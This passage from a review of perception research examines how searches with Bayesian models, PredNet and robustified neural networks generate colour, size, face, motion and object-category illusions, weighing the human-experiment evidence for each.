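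*Illumination assumptions account for individual differences in the perceptual interpretation* (2017), which surveyed about 13,000 people online, concludes that the colours people see in the dress depend on their assumptions about the lighting. Witzel, Racey and O'Regan (2017) reach the same conclusion in *The most reasonable explanation of "the dress"*. Witzel and Toscani (2020), in *How to make a #theDress*, transferred the dress's bluish and brownish colours to pictures of other objects. About 70 people judged both the new pictures and the dress, and their answers were correlated, from 0.25 for an egg to 0.59 for a tie. People who thought that the dress was in shadow were also more likely to see it as white and gold (a correlation of 0.48). But Witzel and Toscani warn that most of this evidence is correlational. Someone might see a white dress first and then conclude from its bluish tint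 that it is in shadow.

Viewers' disagreement about the colours supports the general idea that people interpret images using different expectations. It supports this particular model less strongly, because the model can find a picture that divides viewers but can't predict who will see which colour, or how many will. A search could target disagreement directly by running the model with two different priors and looking for an image for which the two inferred colours differ as much as possible. Researchers could then measure each viewer's expectations before showing the image, and test whether the model predicts that person's answer.

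### Tables that look nearer than they are

The second application concerns size and distance. A small table nearby and a large table far away can have the same outline in a picture. Tourists use this ambiguity in photos where they pretend to hold up a distant monument. The Bayesian model has to infer how big each table is and where it stands.

In the model, a camera points at the centre of the scene from 8 to 16 units away. Each side of a table is between 0.5 and 4 units long, and each table's position varies around the centre with a standard deviation of 2. The search adjusts the camera and the tables so that the model places the first table closer to the centre than it really is. In one resulting image, two tables that stand far apart look stacked one on top of the other. A film of the scene from a moving camera shows the gap between them.

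The table's position in the simulated scene can be measured, so a viewer who sees a stack has misjudged it. However, there is little evidence about what viewers see. Chandra and colleagues write that the pictures fool "human intuitions", and a caption adds that most people infer the wrong geometry, but they report no experiment, number of viewers or success rate. Looking at the pictures may convince readers that a few examples work, but it doesn't show how often the search succeeds.

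The model's task is also easier than a person's. Its input is a list of table corners, already in order and grouped by table, so it doesn't have to find the tables in a picture. A person might notice other cues, such as texture or the way the legs meet the floor, and these could weaken an illusion that works on bare corners.

### Faces that change expression with the light

For the third application, the researchers looked for a face whose expression seems to change when the light moves. They used the Basel Face Model, a program that generates a three-dimensional face from two lists of numbers, one describing the person's identity and the other the expression. Their Bayesian model treats the face and the direction of light as random and infers the expression from the picture.

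The search renders the same face twice, lit from opposite directions, and looks for a face whose two expressions, as inferred by the model, differ as much as possible. For most faces this difference is small. The model can easily infer the expression of a randomly generated face, and moving the light hardly changes how the face looks to people either. The search has to find the rare face that seems, for example, neutral in one light and smiling in the other. The face has the same shape in both pictures, so any change of expression that a viewer sees is a false judgement.

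Chandra and colleagues ran this search from 100 random starting points and found about 10% of the results "compelling to our eyes". They 3D-printed the best three, and the expressions on the prints also seemed to change when they shone a flashlight on them from different directions, so the effect isn't just a quirk of the rendering software. But the 10% is a rough estimate at best, because the only judges were the researchers, who knew what the pictures were supposed to do.

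They name several reasons for the low yield. The most common was a mismatch between the model and human face perception. In unusual lighting, the model infers the correct expression more reliably than people do. A face that people would misread but the model would not therefore scores poorly, and the search passes it over. A stand-in model needs to make the same mistakes as people, so a more accurate one could make the search worse.

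This accounts for the illusions that the search missed. It doesn't fully explain why so many of the faces that the search did produce were unconvincing, since a successful search finds a face that the model misreads. Some of these faces may reflect errors that the model makes and people don't.

The Basel Face Model also relies mostly on data from European faces, so the Bayesian model's prior doesn't match the variety of human faces. Some illusions worked on screen but not as 3D prints, because the rendering software leaves out cast shadows, such as the one a nose throws across a cheek. Chandra and colleagues expect that a model tuned more closely to human perception would give a higher yield, but they didn't test this.

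### Searching for ambiguity instead of error

The original method works only when everything the model infers can vary smoothly, like a colour or a position. It can't produce a new version of Rubin's figure, which people see as either a vase or two faces, because the model would have to choose between two options.

Arya, Seyer and colleagues, including Chandra, removed this limit in principle in *Differentiating Metropolis-Hastings to Optimize Intractable Densities* (2023). Their method keeps the accept-or-reject step that the earlier program left out. A tiny change in the input rarely turns an acceptance into a rejection, but when it does, later samples can be quite different. The program therefore simulates an alternative run in which one decision went the other way, and weights the difference between the two runs by how readily that decision would flip. This gives a gradient without the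 earlier bias, and the method also works for yes-or-no variables.

Arya and colleagues tried the search on a small numerical puzzle with three overlapping bell curves, centred on −2.5, 2 and 5. Given a number drawn from one of the curves, the model has to infer which curve it came from. The search looks for the number that makes this hardest, and it found the answer in about 100 steps. They left images and videos for future work. An image found this way would be ambiguous, and a viewer who picked either interpretation might be correct. It would differ from the dress, where most people are confident in what they see but disagree with each other.

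Others have used similar gradients outside perception. *Gradient Estimation via Differentiable Metropolis-Hastings* (2024) uses them to measure how sensitive statistical conclusions are to their assumptions. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) describes how an attacker could alter a model's input until its predictions come close to those the attacker chose. This is much like the thermometer problem, except that the target is a machine.

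### Animations that mislead viewers about weight

*Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) extended the search from pictures to short animations. The model stands in for a viewer who infers characters' goals from their actions. If a character takes a step that would be a good way to reach a goal, the model assigns that goal a higher probability.

In their first experiment, a robot and a walking cube of cheese move around a kitchen. The search builds an animation step by step, choosing movements that make the model more confident that the robot is helping the cheese. For comparison, the researchers made animations in which the robot followed its best plan for helping. In these, the robot often looked indifferent, because an efficient helper has nothing to do if the cheese is already where it wants to be.

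They made 20 animations of each kind, using random seeds 0 to 19 without picking out good ones, and showed subsets to 98 people. On average, 73% of viewers said the robot was helping in the searched animations, compared with 6% for the ordinary ones. For a robot that hinders the cheese, the figures were 62% and 29%. This is much better evidence about yield than the colour experiment provides, but these animations aren't illusions, because they show the relationship their makers intended.

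Chandra and colleagues had to change the viewer model before searching it. Earlier work had used it only on handmade stories with sensible characters, so it assumed that every character acts rationally. An optimizer can produce senseless movements that such a model still interprets as signs of a goal. The researchers therefore added the possibility that a character is acting at random, and made the search avoid animations for which the model infers this.

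Their second experiment did produce a false judgement about a physical quantity. In a physics simulation, a hopping lamp pulls a box up a hill. The stand-in model compares the lamp's movements with those of a lamp pulling a light box and a lamp pulling one five times as heavy. The search adjusts the movements until the model is confident that the box is heavy, while the simulated box stays light, and the lamp ends up seeming to struggle.

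Thirty-five people watched pairs of these animations and chose the one with the heavier box. When the lamps moved normally, people picked the heavy box over the light one 97% of the time, so they could judge weight well. But 95.7% thought the struggling lamp's box was heavier than an equally light box, and 68.6% thought it was heavier than the box that weighed five times as much. Unlike the eraser pictures, these animations led most viewers to the specific error that the search was meant to produce.

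*Inverse Inverse Graphics* (Chandra, 2023), a thesis covering both projects, attributes this success to Bayesian models capturing human intuitions better than typical neural networks do. The projects' experiments don't settle whether that is the reason. They compare images found by the search with control images, and animations found by the search with ordinary ones, but none runs the same search with a neural network in place of the Bayesian model.

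## Can a network that predicts video find still pictures that seem to move?

Some still pictures seem to move. In the best-known one, Rotating Snakes by the psychologist Akiyoshi Kitaoka, rings of repeating black, blue, white and yellow pieces appear to turn. Proposed causes include eye movements and differences in how quickly the brain processes high-contrast and low-contrast areas. According to *Neural networks reveal candidate computational mechanisms underlying anomalous motion illusions*, researchers have not agreed on a single explanation.

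A search for new motion illusions doesn't need an explanation of why they work if it has a model that predicts the motion people see. Sinapayen and Watanabe used PredNet, a neural network that predicts the next frame of a video, and found still pictures in which many people see motion. It's less clear how much PredNet contributed, because the researchers also chose a layout and a scoring rule that favour such pictures.

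### PredNet and the Rotating Snakes

PredNet's design follows predictive coding, a theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and learns from its errors. Each of the network's four layers predicts its own next input and passes only the error to the layer above. In *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018) trained PredNet on about 530,000 frames from cameras that people wore on their caps during a day at Disney World.

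They then gave the trained network 20 identical copies of a still picture as video frames and had it predict the next three. The correct prediction is more copies of the same picture. To check for motion, they compared the first two predicted frames using an optical-flow program, which picks out points in one image, finds them in the next, and draws an arrow (a motion vector) to show how each point shifted.

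For Rotating Snakes, the arrows ran around the ring in the direction that people see. For a control picture with the same shapes and colours in an order that looks still to people, the predictions contained no rotation. In a picture with four rings, PredNet predicted clockwise motion for some and counterclockwise motion for others, again matching what people see. The predicted shifts were tiny, averaging 0.08 pixels in the four-ring picture and 0.01 pixels in its control.

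Watanabe and colleagues point out that PredNet matches human perception only partly. It predicted that all four rings would turn at the same time, whereas people usually see no motion in the ring they are attending to. The illusion is strongest away from the centre of gaze, but PredNet processes every part of the picture the same way.

The training video also had a bug that showed the same two frames in a row, as the researchers explain in *Sample Weight Models for Predictive Coding Deep Neural Network*, a note released with the network. The bug doesn't seem to have caused the result, because *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks* (Kirubeswaran and Storrs, 2023) reports the same rotation in a version trained on corrected video.

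### How EIGen scores a picture

Sinapayen and Watanabe named their search program EIGen, for Evolutionary Illusion Generator. Small networks generate its pictures by taking each pixel's position and returning its brightness or colour. EIGen mutates these networks and keeps the best in each family, as the introduction described. It scores a picture by giving PredNet 20 copies of it and measuring the motion in the prediction. Since the picture is still, any predicted motion counts as illusory.

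The obvious objective is to make the predicted motion as large as possible, but this didn't work well. Very long arrows tend to come from instability in the optical-flow program. Other scoring rules produced pictures for which PredNet predicted motion, but neither the researchers nor the people they informally asked saw any. By trial and error, they arrived at this rule:

1. Discard any arrow longer than 0.3.
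2. If fewer than 24 arrows remain, the score is 0.
3. Otherwise, score = 0.7 × alignment + 0.3 × strength.

To compute alignment, the program rescales all the arrows to the same length and measures how much their x and y components vary:

alignment = ½ × [(1 − Vx²) + (1 − Vy²)]

where Vx and Vy are the variances of the two components. If every arrow points the same way, both variances are 0 and alignment is 1. To compute strength, the program divides the average size of the arrows' x components by 0.3, the greatest length allowed, and lowers the result slightly if the arrows differ in length.

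For example, suppose 30 arrows, each 0.2 long, all point along the x axis. Alignment is 1 and strength is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67, so the score is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. If the arrows were half as long, the score would be 0.8, still enough to stop the search. If they stayed 0.2 long but pointed in random directions, both variances would be about 0.5, alignment would be 0.75 and strength would be about 0.42, so the score would drop to about 0.65. The score therefore depends more on how orderly the motion is than on how strong it is.

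The researchers also fixed the layout of every picture as circles divided into concentric bands, with the patterns in neighbouring bands running in opposite directions. This makes it easy for the search to produce opposing motions side by side, which the researchers had found to strengthen illusions. Rotating Snakes often has a similar structure, as do the pictures from *Self-Animating Images*. The layout alone doesn't create an illusion, since bands filled with random colours don't seem to move.

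### What 293 people saw

Sinapayen and Watanabe tested the pictures in an online survey on 28 March 2025. The 293 participants looked at ten images, two of them made by people: Rotating Snakes and the Fraser-Wilcox illusion, an older design of repeating light-to-dark gradients. EIGen had made the other eight:

- two black-and-white designs with predicted rotation
- two black-and-white designs with predicted expansion or contraction
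- two colour designs with predicted expansion or contraction
- a design that happened to resemble a known illusion
- a control for which PredNet predicted no motion

The first six of these were the first designs to score above 0.8.

Participants rated the motion in each image from 0 to 5. The researchers divided each person's ratings by that person's highest rating, to allow for differences in how readily people see such motion. Rotating Snakes had a median score of 1, the highest possible, and the Fraser-Wilcox illusion had a median of 0.25. The black-and-white rotating designs scored between these two and highest among the machine-made pictures, although the differences among the machine-made pictures were generally not significant. Most people saw some motion in the rotating designs. The colour designs had a median of 0, but about a third of people saw some motion in them.

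Everyone's answers for the control fell in the lowest of three categories, so people weren't reporting motion in every picture. However, the score is a poor guide to how strong an illusion will be. All six designs passed the same threshold, yet their medians ranged from zero to above that of a classic illusion.

People also often saw a different kind of motion from the one PredNet predicted. Those who saw movement mostly described it as rotation, even when PredNet had predicted expansion or contraction. Only one design led most of them to report expansion or contraction, as predicted. The circular layout may suggest turning. Some people mentioned flickering, shaking or ghost images instead, so a high rating doesn't always mean the person saw the predicted motion. The survey didn't ask which way each band seemed to turn, which would have been a stricter test.

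### Does PredNet deserve the credit?

PredNet, the scoring rule and the ring layout all shaped these pictures, and the survey can't separate their contributions. Its only control was a picture with no predicted motion. A more informative comparison would use designs with the same rings and similar gradients but low scores from PredNet. If people saw as much motion in those designs, PredNet would have added little.

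In the earlier failures, PredNet predicted motion in pictures that looked still to people, which shows that it wasn't enough without the right scoring rule. Sinapayen and Watanabe acknowledge that they have no justification for three of the four conditions behind their rule and layout. They also can't tell whether a picture fails because of errors in PredNet or flaws in the rule.

Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues (2022) provide some evidence about the rings in *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images*. They gave PredNet 300 motion illusions and 1,200 ordinary paintings and photographs. On average it predicted much more motion for the illusions, but it also predicted strong motion in small parts of a few ordinary images. The researchers cut one such patch from a photograph of a building and another from a painting with columns, and joined 20 copies of each into a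 ring.

Five people, including two of the researchers, viewed the rings out of the corner of one eye. The rings turned slowly at various speeds, and the researchers worked out the speed at which each ring would look still. A ring that looks still only when it is turning clockwise, for instance, must seem to turn counterclockwise when it isn't moving. By this measure, all five people saw both rings turn when they were still, at between 0.18 and 0.96 degrees per second.

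All five people saw the ring made from the photograph rotate in the direction PredNet had predicted for its patch, but they saw the ring made from the painting rotate opposite to the prediction for its patch. When the researchers gave PredNet the finished rings, it predicted no consistent rotation for either. Kobayashi and colleagues report no rings made from patches where PredNet had predicted no motion, so many other lopsided patches might have worked just as well.

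PredNet also gives different results each time someone trains it. Kirubeswaran and Storrs trained ten new copies on the same video, starting from different random connections. For Rotating Snakes in colour, four copies predicted rotation in the direction that people see, one predicted the opposite direction, and five predicted weak motion or no motion resembling rotation. For a colour version of the Fraser-Wilcox illusion, four predicted clockwise rotation and four predicted counterclockwise. Networks that were better at predicting video tended to predict slightly less illusory motion, so better training probably wouldn't help.

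People also vary in what they see. In the original study of the Fraser-Wilcox illusion, 41% of participants saw no motion, saw it in the opposite direction from the majority, or saw it change direction. So a single copy of PredNet might resemble some viewers and not others. But a search that uses one copy, as EIGen does for each kind of picture, could produce designs that work only on that copy. Using several copies in the search would reduce this risk, much as adversarial examples optimized against several classifiers transfer better to a new one.

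People also see Rotating Snakes turn in a greyscale version, but none of the ten new networks predicted rotation for it. Kirubeswaran and Storrs trained ten more on greyscale video, and these also failed. Yet EIGen's best designs came from a PredNet trained on greyscale video, and its weak ones came from the colour version, the kind that can reproduce Rotating Snakes. A model's ability to reproduce Rotating Snakes therefore seems to be a poor guide to how useful it will be in a search for new illusions.

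One possible reason is that the two illusions have different structures. Rotating Snakes has separate blocks of colour, whereas EIGen's black-and-white designs have smooth gradients like those in the Fraser-Wilcox illusion. Kirubeswaran and Storrs suggest that PredNet may preserve low-contrast areas less well as it predicts further ahead. A gradient would then fade from one end to the other, and the optical-flow program would register the fading as motion. EIGen would then be searching for gradients that fade in an orderly way, and people might see those gradients as moving for some other reason. The researchers haven't tested this explanation, and they say it fits Rotating Snakes less easily.

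### Illusions that people had already found

EIGen often produces designs that people had already invented. One frequent result closely resembles a version of the Fraser-Wilcox illusion that Kitaoka made in 2011. When EIGen can use only pure black and pure white, its search always arrives at a ring-shaped version of another Kitaoka design, *School of Medaka*.

The 2011 design is the better evidence for PredNet. Nobody trained the network on illusions, and it predicts motion for the design in the same direction that people see, so the agreement is unlikely to be pure chance. But the search used rings and a scoring rule that already reflected what the researchers knew about successful illusions.

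The medaka result is much weaker. PredNet predicts almost no motion for the design, and one of the two researchers sees none in either EIGen's version or Kitaoka's original. In the survey, EIGen's version had a median of 0. The search rediscovered a known design, but most participants didn't experience the illusion.

Finding a new kind of illusion is harder. Gomez-Villa, whose group made the brightness and colour illusions described earlier, says in *Fooling You, Fooling Me* (Communications of the ACM) that the tricky part is discovering the initial phenomenon. EIGen's images are new, but like the brightness illusions, they mostly seem to be variations on an effect that psychologists already knew.

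### Other models of motion

*The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity* (Bach and Atala-Gérard, 2020) describes another model that predicts rotation in Rotating Snakes. It is an array of simple motion detectors whose output levels off when the signal is strong, and it has no adjustable settings. It also correctly predicts that certain combinations of grey make the rings seem to turn the other way. The retrained PredNets couldn't do this because they predicted no rotation for greyscale versions. This makes the motion-detector model an obvious candidate to replace PredNet in a search.

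Most other motion models look less promising. In *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that estimate motion between video frames, not including PredNet. They used greyscale, blue-yellow and red-green versions of Rotating Snakes, along with controls with the same pieces rearranged to remove the illusion. They scored each model's output against the rotation that people see, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for rotation in the opposite direction.

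Nearly all the models detected rotation when a picture actually turned. For the illusion, most scored close to zero and did not distinguish it from its control. This is partly because these models compare two frames, which contain no motion if they are identical, whereas PredNet has to generate a new frame and can get it wrong. The researchers also shifted the picture slightly between frames to imitate the eye movements that help people see the illusion, but most models then detected only the shift.

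Only one model, Dual, partly separated the illusion from the controls, and it did so only with the simulated eye movements. Dual has one pathway that responds to moving patterns of brightness and another that learns more complex kinds of motion. Removing either pathway made its output match human perception much less closely. With small, controlled shifts, Dual's output matched the direction people see in the greyscale and blue-yellow versions, but it was often in the wrong direction for the red-green version.

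These results depended on the details of the eye movements. When Rosario and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations per version with random shifts, Dual separated the illusion from its control for both colour versions, but no longer for the greyscale one. The direction of a shift also affected where in the picture the predicted rotation appeared.

If a model responds the same way to the illusion and its control, a search using that model would not favor the illusion. Dual might do better, but the search would have to average Dual's predictions over many simulated eye movements for every candidate picture. Otherwise, it could select pictures for which Dual predicts motion with only one shift, while a real viewer's eyes move in many directions.

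## Can small changes found with a neural network alter which object people see?

Small changes can alter which object people see, but early experiments found only a slight effect. In 2018, researchers shifted people's choices a little by flashing altered photographs for less than a tenth of a second. By 2023, another group could alter a photograph of one animal so that most people reported a different one, and looking longer made little difference. That group found its changes using a network trained to resist adversarial examples. It's less clear whether people who reported the second animal were mistaken, because the changes may have added parts of it to the picture.

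### Cats and dogs flashed for 63 milliseconds

Elsayed and colleagues expected any effect on people to be small, so they made the task hard by showing each picture only briefly. People then make more mistakes, which makes a slight influence on their choices easier to measure. A brief glimpse also leaves the brain's feedback connections little time to act, and the networks in the experiment had no such connections.

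The experiment used three pairs of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. For each photograph, the researchers searched for a perturbation that made ten networks assign it to the other category in its pair. No colour value could change by more than 32 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a change large enough for people to notice. The researchers also put a layer in front of each network that blurs the picture away from its centre, as the eye does, so that the search couldn't use details that people can't see.

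The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a rapid series of random high-contrast patterns. They then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

Any visual noise might make people less accurate, so the researchers also tested each perturbation flipped upside down. Flipping keeps the amount of noise the same, but the noise no longer lines up with the picture. People made more errors with the original perturbations than with the flipped ones. The difference was probably between 4 and 9 percentage points, according to *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which reported the same data again.

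In another condition, neither answer was correct. A participant sorting cats from dogs might see an airplane that the search had altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog. The limit for these pictures was 40 steps. For all three pairs of categories, people chose the category the search had targeted more than half the time. This is better evidence of transfer than the extra errors, because people have no reason to prefer "dog" to "cat" when a picture is merely harder to see.

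People with unlimited time generally still saw the original object. Elsayed and colleagues took this as a sign that their changes had fooled participants without altering what the pictures showed. But it also means that people corrected their mistakes when they could look for longer.

### Guessing what a network saw

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked whether people can work out why a network gave a strange answer. They mostly used pictures that other researchers had made to fool networks, without considering human vision. The first experiment used 48 abstract patterns that a network confidently labelled as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. Participants saw each pattern with two labels, the network's and one taken at random from the other patterns, and guessed which the network had chosen. They were right 74% of the time, compared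 with 50% by chance.

This is a forced choice: people had to pick one of the answers offered. Someone who sees an orange-yellow blob can choose "bagel" over "pinwheel" because of the colour, without seeing a bagel. Zhou and Firestone considered this problem and ran harder versions, including one with all 48 labels on the screen. They reported that 88% of participants still agreed with the network more often than chance.

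That percentage makes the agreement sound stronger than it was. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that a participant could count as agreeing with the network after matching it on only two of the 48 patterns. By their calculation, about 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing. The average participant matched the network on about 10% of the patterns, compared with 2% by chance, and nobody matched it on as many as half.

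Dujmović and colleagues then changed the wrong answers people could choose from. One pattern, which the network labelled "volcano", contains a fluorescent orange curve, so they offered "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which could contain such a curve. With labels chosen this way for ten patterns, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance. With random wrong labels, they agreed 49.8% of the time. The network had been more than 99% confident in its label when choosing from all 1,000 of its categories. So people could mostly tell what sort of thing a pattern resembled, but not which object the network had picked.

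Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and looking to *be* that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone mistaking it for one. They also doubted that people could find the gibbon in the altered panda photograph, even in a forced choice.

### Smaller changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2018 experiment, tested perturbations closer in size to those that fool networks. They changed each colour value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps out of 255 and let people look for as long as they liked.

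Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Because both versions showed the same object, such as an omelette, the object itself couldn't determine the choice, so even a slight influence from the perturbations could be detected.

There were three main versions of the task, each with almost 400 participants:

- For a photograph of a cat, the search made one version more cat-like to the networks and the other less cat-like.
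- For a photograph of something else, the search made one version more cat-like. The other had the same perturbation flipped left to right.
- The search altered one version toward a first category and the other toward a second. Some questions asked which looked more like the first category, and others asked about the second.

The last version is the most convincing, because people who just picked the sharper or less distorted picture would have made the same choice whichever question they were asked.

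In all three versions, people were slightly more likely than chance to choose the picture that the networks favoured. Averaged over the four perturbation sizes, the estimated advantage was 3 to 5 percentage points for the first version and 5 to 7 for the other two. Larger perturbations had a larger effect, but even a change of 2 steps had a reliable effect. At this size in the third version, people's choices followed the perturbation 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that the search had not used. People's choices would follow it 52% of the time if the perturbation decided 4 answers in every 100 and they guessed the rest.

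These perturbations don't change which object people see. When people named the object in a single altered picture, they made few errors, even at 16 steps. People were more likely to call one omelette "cat-like" than another, but that is very different from seeing a cat. The experiment shows that people respond to something in the perturbations, but it isn't evidence of an illusion.

The choice of network may also matter. Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations from convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of an image, and self-attention networks, which can directly relate distant parts. When both types altered the same photograph toward the same category, people more often chose the self-attention version as the better example of that category. The self-attention perturbations tended to follow the edges of objects, and people's preference was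 weakly correlated with how many edges a perturbation contained (0.16). A search that changes shapes may therefore affect people more than one that adds scattered noise.

### Training a network to resist the search

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, got a far larger effect by changing the network that they searched. They used robustified networks, which someone has trained on adversarial examples so that small perturbations no longer mislead them easily. The training repeats three steps:

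1. Take a training photograph and its correct label.
2. Search for the perturbation, within a fixed pixel budget, that makes the network's answer as wrong as possible.
3. Adjust the network's connections so that it gives the correct label to the altered photograph.

Ordinary training skips the second step. In symbols, robust training looks for the network f that minimizes the average, over all training photographs x with labels y, of

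max L(f(x + δ), y), over every perturbation δ no larger than the budget

where L measures how wrong the answer is. The network therefore has to do well on the worst version of each photograph that the search can find, instead of on the photograph itself.

Gaziv and colleagues compared an ordinary network with three robustified ones of the same design. They had training budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

The researchers froze each trained network and used it to search for perturbations to new photographs. For disruption, the search moved the network's answer away from the original category, toward any other. For targeted change, it moved the answer toward one chosen category. Both searches took a small step along the gradient and shrank the perturbation if it exceeded the budget, repeating this up to about 2,000 times for the largest budgets.

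### Nine kinds of animal

The photographs showed dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs or insects. The researchers recruited 119 participants online, who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then a blank grey screen for another 200, with no masking pattern. Nine category buttons then appeared in random positions, and participants chose the one that best described the picture, with no time limit. Some trials showed only a circle or a triangle, which let the researchers estimate how often each person answered carelessly and correct for it.

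When images were changed with a pixel budget of 30, using the network trained with a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers differed from the original category. When the changes were designed to make people see a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Changes of the same size made with the ordinary network had almost no effect. In follow-up tests of whether the changes disrupted recognition of the original category, varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

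In this experiment, adversarial examples made with the robustified networks transferred to people, but those made with the ordinary network barely did. The results for the robustified networks contradict the view, still common in 2022, that adversarial examples made with neural networks don't transfer to people. Elsayed and colleagues had already found some transfer from ordinary networks, but only by flashing the pictures and measuring small differences. Gaziv and colleagues call the perturbations "wormholes" because each is a short route from a picture of one animal to a picture that people report as quite a different animal.

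The percentages also come close to measuring what share of the generated pictures work, because the researchers picked the starting photographs at random, used every other category as a target, and didn't select the pictures that looked best. But like the 70% for brightness illusions, the 60% is a share of answers, not of pictures. Some pictures had only two viewers, so the experiment gives little information about individual pictures.

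The search also worked from other starting points:

| Starting picture | Share of answers that matched the target |
|---|---|
| Photographs from the collection used in training | 60% |
| Pictures of the same animals from other sources | 51% |
| Miscellaneous photographs from the internet | 55% |
| Random noise | 70% |

People were still harder to mislead than a second network, which the researchers had trained in the same way as the first but had not used to find the perturbations. People typically needed a perturbation about twice as large before their answers changed as often as the second network's.

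### How large is a pixel budget of 30?

The budget limits the total size of a perturbation. To compute this size, square the change to every colour value in the picture, add the squares and take the square root. The pictures measure 224 by 224 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 150,528 values. Each value runs from 0 to 1. If every value changed by the same amount, that amount would be

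30 / √150,528 = 30 / 388 ≈ 0.077

or about 20 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. This is an average (the root-mean-square, to be exact), and the search can distribute the change unevenly. If it altered only a tenth of the values, each could change by about 62 steps. The limits in the earlier experiments worked differently, because they applied to each value separately.

By this measure, the perturbations aren't tiny. An average of 20 steps is more than the 16 that Veerabadran and colleagues allowed for any single value, so this strong effect came from larger changes than their weak one. But two photographs from the collection are typically about 130 apart, so a budget of 30 takes a picture less than a quarter of the way to another typical photograph.

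The size of the changes alone can't explain the effect, because the ordinary network's changes had the same size limit. Gaziv and colleagues also tried blending each picture with a randomly chosen photograph of the target animal, up to the same limit. At a limit of 30, this didn't make people choose the target any more often. They also estimate that people can still recognize objects after *random* changes of this size.

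### Why does robust training help?

An ordinary network can recognize a dog by anything that tends to appear with dogs in its training photographs, including patterns too faint for people to notice. Changing these faint patterns is the easiest way to raise the network's "dog" score in a search, but people see only noise in the resulting image. Robust training makes the faint patterns useless to the network.

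Suppose a network could recognize dogs either by a faint texture, which a perturbation of size 1 can fake, or by the shape of the muzzle, which takes a perturbation of size 10 to fake. During training, the search for perturbations that fool the network is limited to size 3, which is enough to fake or erase the texture in any photograph. A network that relies on the texture will keep getting the wrong answer, so it has to learn to use the muzzle. When researchers later search this network with a limit of 30, changing the texture has little effect, so the search has to change the muzzle, which people also use to recognize dogs.

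This would also explain why the network trained with a budget of 1 affected people less. With that budget, the training search can't produce a pattern that takes a perturbation of size 2, so the network can still rely on that pattern. But for perturbations of the same size, the network trained with a budget of 10 changed people's answers less than the one trained with a budget of 3.

Comparisons between networks fit this account. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) fitted networks to brain scans of people looking at photographs, then searched for small perturbations that changed the predicted brain response (*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*). Perturbations from ordinary networks mostly failed to transfer to other networks. Those from robustified networks transferred better and made changes that looked meaningful. This is what one would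 expect if each ordinary network relies on its own set of faint patterns. But the researchers tested only models, so they don't know whether the perturbations change activity in a real brain.

### Robust networks still disagree with people

Robust training constrains a network's answers only for images close to ordinary photographs. A search can find images further away, where the training does little to constrain its answers.

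Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, adjusted the input to an image generator until one robustified network confidently gave the picture one label, such as "lion", and another confidently gave it a different one, such as "race car". They made 1,008 of these pictures using four networks, and 60 people chose between the two labels for a share of them, with no time limit.

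The four networks matched people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because the two networks being compared always disagreed and each answer matched exactly one of them. One network could still have matched people much better than the others, but none did. The majority answer of the other viewers predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time, so the pictures weren't simply unclear.

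Seventeen other robustified networks, which the search had not used, give a fairer estimate of the general gap between networks and people. On average, they agreed with a given person on 67.3% of the pictures, while two people agreed with each other on 81.3%. Networks that resisted perturbations better did not agree with people more often.

A robustified network is therefore a better stand-in model for a search than an ordinary one, but it can still lead to pictures that people read differently. Some of the mismatch seems to be specific to each network, because each of the four original networks did better, at 65% to 72%, on pictures made using the other three. Using several robustified networks at once, as Elsayed and colleagues did with ordinary ones, might therefore produce more pictures that work on people, but Reznik and colleagues didn't test this.

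### Are people misled, or has the search drawn a second animal?

Like Elsayed and colleagues, Gaziv and colleagues count an answer as an error if it differs from the category of the original photograph. But with a budget of 30, the search may have added enough of a second animal, such as a bird's beak and feathers on a dog, to make the new answer reasonable.

The results from random noise suggest that the search adds features of the target animal to the picture. Noise doesn't show any animal, so a person who answers "dog" for altered noise can only be reporting dog-like features that the search added. People chose the target more often for these pictures than for altered photographs, although the noise pictures often looked unconvincing for some targets. Gaziv and colleagues also had the search target two animals at once, such as a frog and a bird. It often combined features of both in one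 picture, and people could recognize them.

*L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024), a later study by a group that includes Gaziv and DiCarlo, supports the same conclusion. The researchers used the search to alter photographs toward their *correct* category. They showed 62 people photographs of 16 kinds of animal for 17 milliseconds each. People correctly named 75% of the original photographs and 84% of those altered with a budget of 20. Three standard ways of enhancing photographs, which mostly adjust things like contrast and lighting, had no significant effect, even though they changed the pictures more.

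Talbot and colleagues then used altered pictures to teach beginners to tell four species of moth apart. For one species, the search had enlarged the distinctive spots on the wings. The changes got weaker as training went on, and the final test used unaltered photographs. People who had trained on altered pictures got 58% right, compared with 47% for those who had trained on ordinary ones, while guessing would give 25%. What they learned from the altered pictures must have applied to real moths.

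If searching toward the right answer exaggerates an animal's real features, searching toward a wrong answer probably adds real features of the wrong animal and may also remove features of the original. In one of Talbot and colleagues' pictures, the search blurred or nearly erased some buffalo standing behind an antelope.

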